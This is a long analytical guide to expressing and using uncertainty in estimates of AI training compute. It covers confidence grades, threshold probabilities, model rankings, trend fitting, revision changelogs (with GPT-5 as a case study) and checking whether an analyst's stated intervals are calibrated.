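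GRADE, the system that many medical guideline panels use to rate evidence, is closer to Epoch AI's scheme. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure reviewers are that the true effect is on one side of a threshold or within a range. Reviewers give a single rating, usually high, moderate, low or very low. They consider imprecision, which depends on the width of the estimate's interval, along with bias, inconsistent results and evidence that addresses a slightly different question. So GRADE combines width and quality in one label, although reviewers normally publish the interval beside it.

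Like GRADE, the six-step procedure above starts with a level that depends on the type of evidence and then adjusts it. In *Core GRADE 4* (2025), randomised trials start at high certainty and other studies of treatments at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for a high risk of bias, and can raise it for well-conducted non-randomised studies that show a large effect. *Core GRADE 4* also recommends being suspicious of a set of small, industry-funded studies. An analyst should be similarly suspicious of a compute figure that helps the company that published it.

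GRADE also avoids the problem of one grade for three numbers, because reviewers rate each outcome, such as strokes prevented or bleeding caused, separately. According to the clinical reference site BMJ Best Practice, they can then give an overall rating, usually the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. Epoch AI also uses the lowest rating, but it doesn't publish the separate ratings, and it counts all three numbers whether or not they matter to the reader.

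### One label or two

A single label has advantages. Someone filtering thousands of models needs one field to sort by, and "moderate confidence" can't quite be proven wrong the way a 90% interval can. Two scales are also harder to use consistently, and the same words mean different things in different systems. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% in American intelligence reports, at least 66% in the IPCC's reports, and a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten in Epoch AI's database.

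Leaks show the weakness of a single label most clearly. Suppose the true total for GPT-4 is in the narrow range if the leak is right, and that if the leak is wrong, the total is as uncertain as any Speculative estimate, with the same central figure. An analyst who thinks the leak is 90% likely to be right would then give a 90% interval of about 1.6× either way, and the grade would be Confident. At 80% the interval is about 4× either way, which makes the grade Likely, and at 50% it is about 15×, which makes it Speculative. The grade changes at about 83% and 63%. Two careful analysts with the same documents and the same arithmetic could choose any of the three grades, and a reader who saw only the grades would not know that the analysts disagreed only about how likely SemiAnalysis was to be right.

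An estimate for MedBERT and one based on a moderately trusted leak could both be graded Likely, but improving them would take different steps. For MedBERT, one email to the researchers about their number format might be enough. The leak-based estimate could be improved only with a confirmation or an independent source.

For a database, one label for the width is the better choice, as long as it applies only to compute and another field describes the source. Epoch AI already has a field for the estimation method, with values such as "Reported", "Hardware" and "Benchmarks". But "Hardware" covers both estimates based on the chip-hours Meta published and estimates based on leaked chip-hours for GPT-4, so the field would also have to show whether the inputs came from the developer.

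An analyst who publishes a single estimate has space for more than a label. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge a conditional finding separately from the condition it depends on, and this works well for leaks. The analyst gives the range that holds if the leak is right, and then a grade that allows for the chance that it is wrong:

> GPT-4 took about 2.5×10^25 FLOP to pre-train (Speculative). If the leaked number of chips and training time are right, the range is 1.8×10^25 to 3.4×10^25. The leak comes from one research firm, OpenAI has not confirmed it, and the utilisation of 30 to 50% is an assumption. If OpenAI confirmed the number of chips and the training time, the grade would rise to Confident.

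## Using the error bars for thresholds, rankings and trends

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took 5×10^25 FLOP to train, and grades the estimate Speculative. The estimate is below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the grade implies about a 37% chance that the true figure is above it.

### From a grade to a probability

The calculation treats the error as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

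1. Divide the half-width of the 90% interval, in orders of magnitude, by 1.645, because 90% of a bell curve is within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. The half-widths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for Confident, Likely and Speculative give standard deviations of 0.30, 0.61 and 0.91.
2. Subtract the base-ten logarithm of the threshold from that of the estimate. For Claude Sonnet 4, this is 25.70 − 26, or −0.30.
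3. Divide the result by the standard deviation, which gives −0.33, and look up the probability for a standard bell curve. In most spreadsheets, NORM.S.DIST(−0.33, TRUE) returns 0.37.

The table gives the chance that the true total is above a threshold. If the same estimate had been graded Likely, that chance would be 31%, and if it had been graded Confident, it would be 16%.

| Estimate compared with the threshold | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
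|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | Under 0.1% | 5% | 14% |
| One fifth | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| Half | 16% | 31% | 37% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 84% | 69% | 63% |
| Five times | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| Ten times | Over 99.9% | 95% | 86% |

A weaker grade moves every probability closer to 50%. The 37% for Claude Sonnet 4 therefore mostly reflects how little outsiders know about the model, and a single disclosure from Anthropic could move it close to 0 or 100%. The percentage is also meaningful only if the estimate and the threshold count the same operations.

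Probabilities are also less sensitive than yes-or-no answers to small changes in an estimate. Epoch AI has published two figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one on each side of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its count of large models uses 6.4×10^25 FLOP, and its analysis of growth since 2010 uses 2.1×10^26. Treated as Likely estimates, these give a 37% and a 70% chance of exceeding the threshold, so a reader of either would know that the answer was in doubt.

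If the analyst has published a range, it is better to use that than the grade. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, based on Anthropic's remarks about its cost. If that is a 90% interval, the model has a better than 95% chance of being above the European threshold of 10^25 and about a 5% chance of being above California's threshold of 10^26.

A bell curve is a poor fit when most of the doubt is about whether a source is right. For example, an estimate of 2.5×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, graded Speculative, converts to a 67% chance of exceeding 10^25. But if the leaked chip count and training time are right, the whole range they imply is above 10^25. An analyst who thinks the leak is 80% likely to be right, and uses the Speculative curve if it is wrong, should put the chance at 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.67, or 93%.

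### Ranking two models

To compare two models, the analyst needs the standard deviation of the gap between their estimates. If the errors are independent, this is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. For two Likely estimates it is about 0.86, so a model with twice the estimated compute of another has only a 64% chance of having used more.

For 90% confidence in the order, two Confident estimates have to differ by a factor of about 3.6, two Likely estimates by 13, and two Speculative ones by 45. Most published rankings of leading models fall far short of these standards. A ranking can still be informative when the intervals overlap. For example, the intervals of two Confident estimates that differ by a factor of five overlap, but there is a 95% chance that the model with the higher estimate used more training compute.

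Shared errors make rankings more reliable, because they cancel out. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26 FLOP, three times its figure for Claude Sonnet 4, and grades both Speculative. If the errors were independent, the chance that Opus took more compute would be only 64%. But Epoch AI based both estimates on its estimate for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if that one is too high, the other two probably are too. If the correlation between the errors is 0.9, the chance rises to 88%. It is probably even higher, since Opus is the larger model of the same generation.

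Epoch AI has made this kind of comparison easier for test scores. According to *Our latest work*, its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, moved to a Bayesian model in November 2026, partly so that readers could compare models directly. For training compute, readers still have to do the arithmetic themselves.

When many models are ranked by estimated compute, the estimates at the top tend to be too high. Suppose ten models each took exactly 5×10^25 FLOP, and their estimates have independent Likely errors. The largest estimate would typically be about 8.6 times too high, or 4.3×10^26, because the one that ranks first tends to have a large upward error. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the highest of Epoch AI's estimates to date, month by month. Poleg warns that recent estimates are uncertain and may be revised, but the chart has no error bars. The plotted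 line can never fall, so one large overestimate stays in it until a higher estimate replaces it.

### Counting models above a threshold

Adding up each model's probability of being above a threshold is a better way to count the models above it than the usual method, which is to count the estimates above it. Ten models that each have a 30% chance of being above the threshold add three to the total, even though none of their estimates is above it.

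Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and gives a compute figure for 25 of them. It labels most of these figures High-precision or Low-precision. The following totals treat High-precision as Confident and Low-precision as Likely.

| Label | Models with a figure | Sum of their chances of exceeding 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | 7.3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | 10.0 |
| Speculative | 2 | 1.7 |
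| All | 25 | About 19 |

On average, only about 19 of the 25 models would be above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of about 16 to 22 if the errors are independent. But Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out. If each had a one-in-four chance of being above, they would add 5.5 and bring the expected total back to about 24. In that case, the simple count is roughly right because the models wrongly counted nearly balance those wrongly left out, which can't be relied on elsewhere.

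The remaining eight models on the list have no compute figure. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' computing resources. It did much the same in an older count of models above 10^23 FLOP, identifying 81 models and listing another 86 that might exceed the threshold but had no confirmed training details.

Six of the 25 figures are between 1.0 and 1.2×10^25, so lowering every estimate by a fifth would push all six below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI's own checks suggest that such a shared error is possible. It tested benchmark imputation by hiding the known compute of several models and inferring it from their test scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and five of the seven results it lists were too high. Two models that had used less than 10^25 FLOP had estimates above it. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, took 7.9×10^24 FLOP but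 had an imputed figure of 1.5×10^25. Seven tests are too few to measure the bias, but a regulator who relied on imputed figures could expect some false alarms.

Smaller models are also far more common than large ones, so an analyst who ignores this will count too many models above a threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as Epoch AI's list has above 10^25. With those proportions, a model with a Likely estimate exactly on the threshold would be above it only about a quarter of the time. The 50% in the first table is right only if the analyst has already allowed for how rare such large models are.

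### Forecasting the count

Epoch AI also forecasts how many notable models will exceed a compute threshold. It projects the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, chip price-performance and training time. It assumes the year's other models will be distributed below that run as they were in the past, then draws samples from this distribution and counts how many exceed the threshold. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

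The published forecast has two kinds of uncertainty. The shaded bands are 80% intervals that cover chip price-performance, training time and the spread of compute across models. Epoch AI varies investment, the total number of models and the number near the frontier separately, in three scenarios. The conservative scenario gives 61 models by 2030 and the aggressive one gives 528. Someone who reads only the band around the median will be far too confident. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the range from 61 to 528 is not a 90% interval.

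To test the method, Epoch AI fitted it to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models in 2024. Across four thresholds, the predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. These tests compared the forecasts with counts based on Epoch AI's own estimates, so they couldn't detect an error that affected the estimates both before and after the cut-off.

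Erben and colleagues published a much wider forecast of 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. The range is easy to misread because it combines forecasts for three dates (August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026) and from two mathematical functions fitted to the data. Its lowest and highest numbers come from different forecasts, and the range for any one date is narrower. Epoch AI's count of 33 identified models, from around the middle of 2025, is close to the bottom of the range.

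Erben and colleagues warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold by 2026 and overwhelm the regulator, which helps explain why they want to raise the threshold to 10^26. But a regulator could probably cope with 25 models, and the forecast range is too wide for us to know whether Europe will have closer to 25 or hundreds. The case for a higher threshold therefore has to rest partly on other grounds.

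### What errors do to a growth trend

Analysts usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time, and the slope gives the growth rate. Independent errors in the individual estimates have little effect on that slope. Suppose 30 models are spread evenly over six years, true growth is fivefold a year, and every estimate has a Likely error. Nine times in ten, the errors alone would leave the fitted rate between 3.9 and 6.4. That is within a factor of about 1.3 of the true rate, even though any single estimate could be off by a factor of ten. With 100 models, the range would narrow to between 4.4 and 5.7.

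Shared errors don't shrink as the number of models grows, and their effect depends on where they fall:

- If every estimate is three times too high, the line moves up and the growth rate stays the same.
- If all the models from the last two of the six years are four times too high, a measured rate of 5× a year hides a true rate of about 3.7×.
- If only a third of the models from those two years are four times too high, because they come from one developer, the true rate is about 4.5×.
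- If the overestimate grows by 20% each year, a measured 5× hides a true rate of about 4.2×.

The last of these could happen with benchmark imputation, which tends to overestimate the compute of newer models. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

The one-developer case may apply to Anthropic. In December 2026 the company said that outsiders tend to overestimate Claude's compute, which suggests that their estimates share an error, though nobody outside the company knows how large it is. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4 is half of Vladimir Nesov's old guess and about twice his new one.

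The following intervals are all Epoch AI's.

| Trend | Growth per year | Interval | Source of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 4× to 6× (90%) | Not stated beside the figure |
| Notable models since 2010 | 4.7× | 4.3× to 5.2× (90%) | Standard error of the slope |
| Top 10 models since 2018 | 4.2× | 3.7× to 4.6× (80%) | Resampling the models |
| OpenAI's top models, 2017 to 2024 | 5.3× | 2.5× to 10.2× (90%) | Resampling the models |
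| Training time of frontier language models since 2020 | 1.4× | 1.3× to 1.5× (90%) | Resampling the models |

Resampling, or bootstrapping, means drawing models at random from the dataset, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, refitting the line, and repeating this hundreds of times. It shows how much the slope depends on which models are in the data. The result already reflects independent errors in the estimates, because they add to the scatter around the line, but it leaves out shared errors, because each draw uses the same point estimates. Epoch AI acknowledges this gap in its analysis of models since 2010, stating that it assumes the estimates are unbiased and that noise does not substantially invalidate the findings.

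So none of the growth intervals with a stated method allows for errors shared across estimates. Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6× a year for frontier language models probably doesn't either, since Epoch AI used resampling for a similar trend in 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 5× a year but leaves out the interval. The forecast of model counts allows for 20 to 60% utilisation and for uncertainty about number formats in future training runs, but not for errors in the historical estimates.

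To include shared errors, an analyst can draw one random error in each round of resampling for each group of models that share a developer, source or method, apply it to the whole group, and refit the line. Drawing a separate error for each model as well would count the independent errors twice.

Small datasets make trends unreliable even without shared errors. Epoch AI found a growth rate of 4.4× after February 2022, with an interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. It found a rate of 10.9× for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, with an interval from 4.0× to 62.6×.

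The choice of models can affect a trend as much as errors in the estimates. Epoch AI's growth rate for frontier models since 2018 is 4.2× without the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3× with them. Those two systems used most of their compute to simulate games, so the trend partly depends on which operations count as training.

The starting point also matters when a forecaster extends a trend. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, at 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020, and checked whether growth of 4× a year would have predicted later models. That rate predicted 10^25 FLOP at GPT-4's release date and 4×10^25 at Gemini Ultra's. The estimates for those models were 2×10^25 and 5×10^25. GPT-3 was a good starting point because OpenAI had published its size and training data. A forecast that starts from a Speculative estimate can be off by a factor of 31 even if the growth rate is right.

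Epoch AI shows how to carry the uncertainty in a trend into a forecast. It expected training runs to reach their longest economical length, about nine months, in May 2027. To get an interval around that date, it repeatedly drew a growth rate for training time and a maximum length, and calculated when training time would reach the maximum. In 90% of the draws, the date fell between August 2025 and September 2029.

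### Common misuses

The most common misuse is to quote the midpoint alone. Including the confidence grade and range, as in "5×10^25 FLOP (Speculative, 1.6×10^24 to 1.6×10^27)" for Claude Sonnet 4, adds one line and prevents most of the mistakes above.

Adding up midpoints also gives totals that are too low. Errors of the same ratio don't cancel in a sum, because a model that used ten times its estimate adds far more to the total than a model that used a tenth of its estimate removes. If the errors follow the bell curve, the average true value is 1.3 times the midpoint for a Confident estimate, 2.7 times for a Likely one and nine times for a Speculative one. Much of the Speculative figure comes from values so high that no developer has enough chips to reach them. An analyst estimating the industry's total compute should cap these values at what each developer could plausibly have used.

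Another misuse is to read the ends of the interval as hard limits. If all 1,429 compute figures in Epoch AI's database had well-calibrated 90% intervals, about 143 of the true totals would be outside them. The top of Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is exactly 10^26, but that doesn't prove the model is exempt from California's law.

Using imputed figures to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores is also a mistake. At least five models on Epoch AI's list of those above 10^25 FLOP, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have figures based wholly or partly on imputation. These figures are also unsuitable for comparing how efficiently companies train their models, because a developer with much better algorithms would appear to have used more compute rather than to have used it more efficiently.

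## Recording a revision

An estimate can fall by half because the developer published its token count, or because the analyst corrected an arithmetic mistake, stopped counting reinforcement learning, or replaced a calculation from chips and hours with an operation count. Readers see the same new number in all four cases, but they should react differently. A disclosure affects the estimate for that model and any estimate built on it. An arithmetic mistake is a reason to check the analyst's other work. A change of definition doesn't mean the developer used less compute than previously thought. A change of method may mean that every estimate made the old way is off in the same direction.

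### What an entry contains

| Field | What to write | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The day the published figure changed | Confusion over which figure an older chart or article used |
| Old and new value | Both, even if one is "none" | Readers having to hunt for the earlier figure |
| Old and new grade | Both, with their intervals | Missing a change in certainty when the number stays the same |
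| Definition | The phases and units counted | Mistaking a narrower count for a smaller training run |
| Method | How the analyst reached the figure, and any other estimate it uses | Overlooking a figure that should have changed too |
| Source | The document behind the change, with its date | Arguments about what the analyst knew at the time |
| Reason | New evidence, corrected mistake, changed definition or changed method | Treating all revisions alike |

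Each entry should give only one reason. Suppose an analyst is using the highest total for the invented model, 1.1×10^26 FLOP, and decides to leave out private synthetic data, which lowers it to 7×10^25. On the same day, the developer reveals that reinforcement learning took 3×10^25 FLOP instead of 2×10^25, which raises the total to 8×10^25. A single entry would show a fall of 27%, although the only new evidence raised the estimate. Two entries, with 7×10^25 as the value in between, would show the fall and the rise separately.

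Two tests are enough to classify most of the hard cases. An entry is a corrected mistake if the analyst could have reached the new value from documents already available on the old date, and new evidence otherwise. The second test is whether the old and new figures estimate the same total. If they do, the method changed; if not, the definition changed.

The method field should also name any other estimate that the figure depends on. Inflection AI, for example, said that its model Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1×10^25 FLOP, so 40% is 8.4×10^24. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25 because Inflection had reported that much for an earlier and weaker model. If new evidence raised the GPT-4 figure to 3×10^25, Inflection-2.5 would need its own entry, which might read:

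> On 12 January 2027, the estimate for Inflection-2.5 rose from 1.0×10^25 to 1.2×10^25 FLOP because of new evidence about GPT-4. The grade remains Likely. The estimate covers the final training run and counts one multiply-add as 2 FLOP. It is 40% of the estimate for GPT-4. The percentage comes from Inflection's announcement, and the GPT-4 estimate comes from that model's entry of the same date.

### What Epoch AI records now

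As of May 2026, the changelog in Epoch AI's documentation had three entries, none about an individual model's figure. On 19 June 2024, staff updated the documentation for the launch of a new website and redefined the grades as 90% intervals. On 2 May 2025, they reordered the columns, clarified which models count as "frontier" and changed the formula for power draw. On 22 July 2025, they extended the documentation from notable models to every model in the database.

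These entries are still useful, because a change to a formula or definition can alter many records at once. For example, the power formula now multiplies the computing equipment's draw by a factor that falls gradually from 1.23 for models up to 2008 to 1.08 for models from 2025. Anyone who notices that the power figures for old models have changed can find the explanation in the changelog.

The entry on frontier models is less helpful because it doesn't include the old or new rule. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the overview of its documentation, defines a frontier model as one that was in the top 10 by training compute when it was released, but Epoch AI's list of data fields uses the top 5. A researcher who filters the database by this label can't tell from the changelog which rule is current.

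The June 2024 entry matters most for old grades. Epoch AI's guide still had the earlier verbal definitions on 10 May 2024, so a label from before the change has no interval, and it would be wrong to check it against a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Epoch AI didn't record whether staff re-examined existing labels when the definitions changed, so even a label in a later copy may date from the earlier scheme.

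For each model, the database has a notes field, where staff explain their reasoning, and a field for the estimation method. Both describe only the current figure. Epoch AI lists an estimation method for 1,449 models but a compute figure for only 1,429, so at least 20 models have a method and no figure. The fields don't show whether staff withdrew those figures or never entered them.

According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff add models almost daily and often fill in details later, including compute estimates that take more work. They sync the public file with the database once a day, so a download has the current figures, and the documentation describes no public history for each model.

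The early-2024 guide also lists a "Last modified" date, which the database software updates automatically. The current list of fields leaves it out, although it was still in a copy of the data from March 2026. The date covers the whole record, so it changes even when someone corrects an author's name. Epoch AI also refreshes citation counts at the start of each month, which probably resets the date for many academic models. The date is therefore good evidence that the compute figure hasn't changed since then, but weak evidence that it changed on that day.

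Epoch AI's staff have been recording their reasons for corrections in comments. Under the 2024 guide, a staff member who found an error left a comment on the cell explaining the problem and, ideally, proposing a new value. A colleague decided which value was right, updated the cell, replied and closed the discussion. If nobody could correct the figure, staff labelled the record "Wrong". The comments contained much of what a changelog needs, but the downloadable file has no column for them.

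### Rebuilding a history from old copies

An outsider can recover part of a model's history by comparing dated copies of the file:

1. Collect the copies. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is the obvious place to start. DataHub, a site that hosts open datasets, has a copy dated 19 March 2026. The *Data Dictionary* of another project describes one from 2 May 2026 with 1,011 notable models, and a student's *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report* describes an earlier one with about 981.
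2. Check that each file has loaded properly. DataHub gives about 21,600 rows for the full file, while Epoch AI counts 3,731 models. DataHub probably counted lines of text, and abstracts and notes often contain line breaks.
3. Match the models by name. Epoch AI requires names to be unique, but staff may rename a model, so look for the same developer and release date before deciding that one has vanished.
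4. Compare the compute figure, grade, method and notes. A change in the notes often explains a change in the figure.
5. Date each change to the gap between two copies. A figure that differs between the March and May copies changed at some point in those 44 days.
6. Assign a reason, or write "unknown" if the notes don't support one.

A model can disappear from a copy without anyone deleting it, because under the 2024 guide, records labelled Wrong or Unverified did not appear in the public view of notable models. If a model disappears and later returns with a different figure, staff probably corrected an error in between.

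Other differences come from changes in how the file records data. Epoch AI added a column for fine-tuning compute in November 2023, so a total that fell around then may have fallen only because its fine-tuning share moved to the new column. Training costs were in 2020 dollars in the early guide and are now in 2023 dollars, so a recorded cost can rise because of inflation alone.

In DataHub's newer copies, the full file has columns for lower and upper bounds on training compute, which are more informative than a grade wherever staff have filled them in. The file of frontier models also has separate columns for post-training compute and for compute used in distillation or synthetic data, so a reader can check whether a total changed because its definition changed.

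If a figure changed twice between copies, the method misses the value in between. It also can't recover reasons that staff never wrote in the notes. Anyone who expects to need a model's history should start saving copies of the file now, with the download date in each filename.

### The history of GPT-5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many forecasters expected it to take far more compute than any earlier GPT model. A commenter on *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, started from Epoch AI's figure of 4.6×10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, assumed that frontier compute doubles every five months, and arrived at about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run that large was unlikely. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and the run would have used at least 200,000 of them, which the company also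 needed for its customers and experiments.

In August 2025, Epoch AI placed GPT-5's training compute between that of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 without a rigorous estimate. On 26 September it published *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which explained the ranking but gave no FLOP figure. Epoch AI later gave a median estimate of 5×10^25 FLOP and said the total was probably below 10^26, assuming that reinforcement learning used between 10% and 200% as much compute as pre-training.

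The table lists this history as changelog entries. The grades follow the six-step procedure for new estimates. The last entry is one an outside analyst might add.

| Date | Value (FLOP) | Grade | Definition and method | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | None → between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 | None → Unknown | Comparison with the two models | Epoch AI | First entry |
| 26 September 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged | The same comparison, for the final training run only | Epoch AI | Changed definition |
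| Late 2025 | No figure → 5×10^25, probably below 10^26 | Unknown → Speculative | Pre-training plus an assumed share of reinforcement learning | Epoch AI | Changed method |
| 22 November 2026 | 5×10^25, unchanged | Speculative, unchanged | Unchanged | OpenAI's loss figures | New evidence, too weak to change the figure |

The September entry contains no new number, but its ranking depends on counting only the final training runs. Epoch AI thought that GPT-5 had probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Someone who quoted the ranking without that definition could therefore be wrong about which model used more compute in total.

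Epoch AI also explained the unusual drop. New reinforcement learning techniques had made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training could match $200 million, with $2 million of post-training in both cases. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly, and applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than it could spare.

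A rough reconstruction makes the late-2025 figure easier to judge. If reinforcement learning took 10% to 200% as much compute as pre-training, the total was between 1.1 and 3 times the pre-training compute. Epoch AI's figure of 3.8×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o is a plausible stand-in for GPT-5's pre-training, since Vladimir Nesov guesses that GPT-5.1 came from the same pre-training run as GPT-4o. The total would then be between 4.2×10^25 and 1.1×10^26 FLOP. It would almost exactly match the published median if reinforcement learning took 30% as much compute as pre-training.

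The pre-training figure is uncertain too. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gave GPT-4o an 80% range of 10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP. Combining that with the range for reinforcement learning gives a 90% interval of about 3.2× either way, on the border between Confident and Likely. But that interval holds only if GPT-5 started from GPT-4o's pre-training run or one of similar size. OpenAI has not confirmed this, so Speculative is the safer grade until it does.

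The ranking also depends on which of Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 is right. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 6.4×10^25, but when it gave the median for GPT-5, it put GPT-4.5 above 10^26. The analysis of OpenAI's spending assumed that GPT-4.5 had trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of those ranges give 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and the middle gives about 2.6×10^26. The figure on the list is probably out of date.

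If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4×10^25, and both it and the GPT-5 estimate are graded Likely with independent errors, there is only a 55% chance that GPT-5 took less compute. Epoch AI's statement that GPT-4.5 "very likely" took more makes sense only with the higher figure. A changelog entry for GPT-4.5 would have shown readers which figure Epoch AI was relying on.

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 are indirect evidence about GPT-5's training compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. That fits the idea that GPT-5 had a modest pre-training run, but the evidence is weak for three reasons. Loss is a poor guide to compute. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Finally,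 GPT-5.2 may have a different base model from GPT-5, since its knowledge cutoff is newer and OpenAI reportedly described its architecture as new. An analyst should leave the estimate unchanged but record the evidence, so that nobody later counts the same chart as fresh support.

The Manifold question shows why the first published value needs to be kept. If OpenAI doesn't report a figure, the question resolves on the first credible estimate in Epoch AI's database, and an estimate exactly on the edge of two ranges counts towards the higher one. One commenter listed a range that began at 5×10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's median for GPT-5. If the options kept that boundary, first entries of 4.9×10^25 and 5×10^25 would produce different winners. The current file can't settle a dispute over the first entry if staff have since changed the figure.

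### Better habits elsewhere

Epoch AI's articles sometimes include the kind of note that its database lacks. In *Can AI companies become profitable?* (January 2026), Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimated what OpenAI earned from GPT-5 and its other models while GPT-5 was its main product. On 6 March they added a dated note at the top, explaining that they had raised their estimate of the cost of running the models because of new information, and lowered their estimate of sales and marketing costs after removing the compute used to serve free users.

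The note gives the direction of each change but not its size, because it leaves out the old values and the authors updated the article's text to match the new ones. The second change could be a change in what counts as marketing, or a correction if the January version had counted free users' compute under both headings. The old figures would probably show which it was.

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI published a separate report on switching its Capabilities Index to a Bayesian model. A separate report suits a change that affects every score at once, but a revision to a single model's compute figure needs only a line or two.

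Statistical offices treat revisions as a routine part of publishing. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally releases three estimates of each quarter's gross domestic product, about a month apart, and revises recent years in an annual update. Users know in advance that the first figure will change and roughly when. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs an archive, ALFRED, that lets anyone download an economic series as it stood on a past date, so a researcher can test a forecast against the data the forecaster had.

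European rules already encourage AI developers to keep similar records, though not for the public. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to update their model documentation when the facts change, and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The documentation includes training compute, so the Commission's AI Office, unlike outside analysts, could ask a signatory for its earlier figures and see how they had changed.

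Epoch AI could offer the public something close to ALFRED with little extra work. In early 2024 its software was already saving a backup of the whole table on the first day of each month. Publishing those backups would give outsiders twelve dated copies a year. Software could also compare each day's file with the previous one and, for every figure that changed, fill in the date, the old and new values and grades, and the method. Staff would then only have to name the source, confirm the definition and choose the reason.

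## Reading a revision history

Developers will never confirm or correct most published estimates of training compute, but readers can judge those estimates by how accurate the same analyst's other estimates proved to be. If developers later disclose totals for 20 models whose estimates the analyst graded Likely, and 18 are within 10× of the estimate, readers have good reason to trust the analyst's other Likely grades. If only 12 are, the analyst's unchecked estimates are much less certain than their grades suggest.

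### Which revisions count

Revisions caused by a changed definition have no bearing on accuracy, so the reader should remove them before testing a changelog for bias. Suppose a changelog shows 12 cuts and four increases. An unbiased analyst would make 12 or more cuts in 16 revisions only about 4% of the time, which suggests that this analyst guesses too high. But if seven of the cuts were made when the analyst stopped counting private synthetic data, the remaining five cuts and four increases are no evidence of bias.

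Economists who study official statistics do the same. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) examined revisions to the US government's estimates of gross national product (GNP), a measure of the economy's output. They note that GNP would rise without anyone having made an error if statisticians decided to count the work of homemakers. They therefore used a version of the data with consistent definitions.

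Corrected mistakes and new evidence both bear on accuracy. Mistakes show how careful the analyst is. If the analyst rechecks 50 entries picked at random and finds three that were wrong by more than a factor of three, the rate of such errors among the unchecked entries is probably around 6%, and could plausibly be as high as 15%. New evidence shows whether the error bars were wide enough, especially when it is the developer's own compute total.

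A change of method is harder to use. If an analyst replaces a hardware-based estimate with an operation count and the figure halves, readers learn that the two methods give different results, but not which result is closer to the truth. Such entries are best left out of the tests until the developer publishes a figure.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If developers later disclose the true values for 20 Likely figures, about 18 of the figures should be within 10× of the true value, but the exact number will vary by chance. The table gives the chances of different counts for an analyst whose grades are right and whose errors are independent.

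| Figures within 10×, out of 20 | Chance of a result this low or lower |
|---|---|
| 17 | 32% |
| 16 | 13% |
| 15 | 4% |
| 14 | 1% |

An analyst with 14 hits has almost certainly been overconfident, and a reader can use this result to correct the analyst's unchecked estimates. If the 10× range contains only 70% of the true values, and the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, a 90% range has to extend about 39× in each direction. The analyst's remaining Likely figures are then Speculative at best.

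Twenty cases are still not many. An analyst whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 75% of the time would get 14 or fewer hits just 38% of the time, and would otherwise seem acceptable or nearly so. A perfect score is also weak evidence that the ranges are too wide, since a well-calibrated analyst gets 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. That chance doesn't drop below 5% until there are 29 hits in a row.

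Hits need to be counted separately for each grade. Confident figures usually come from published inputs, so their errors are far smaller than 3× and nearly all the figures will be hits. Adding 20 Confident hits to the 14 out of 20 above gives 34 out of 40, which luck alone would produce about 21% of the time, so pooling the grades would hide the overconfidence in the Likely figures.

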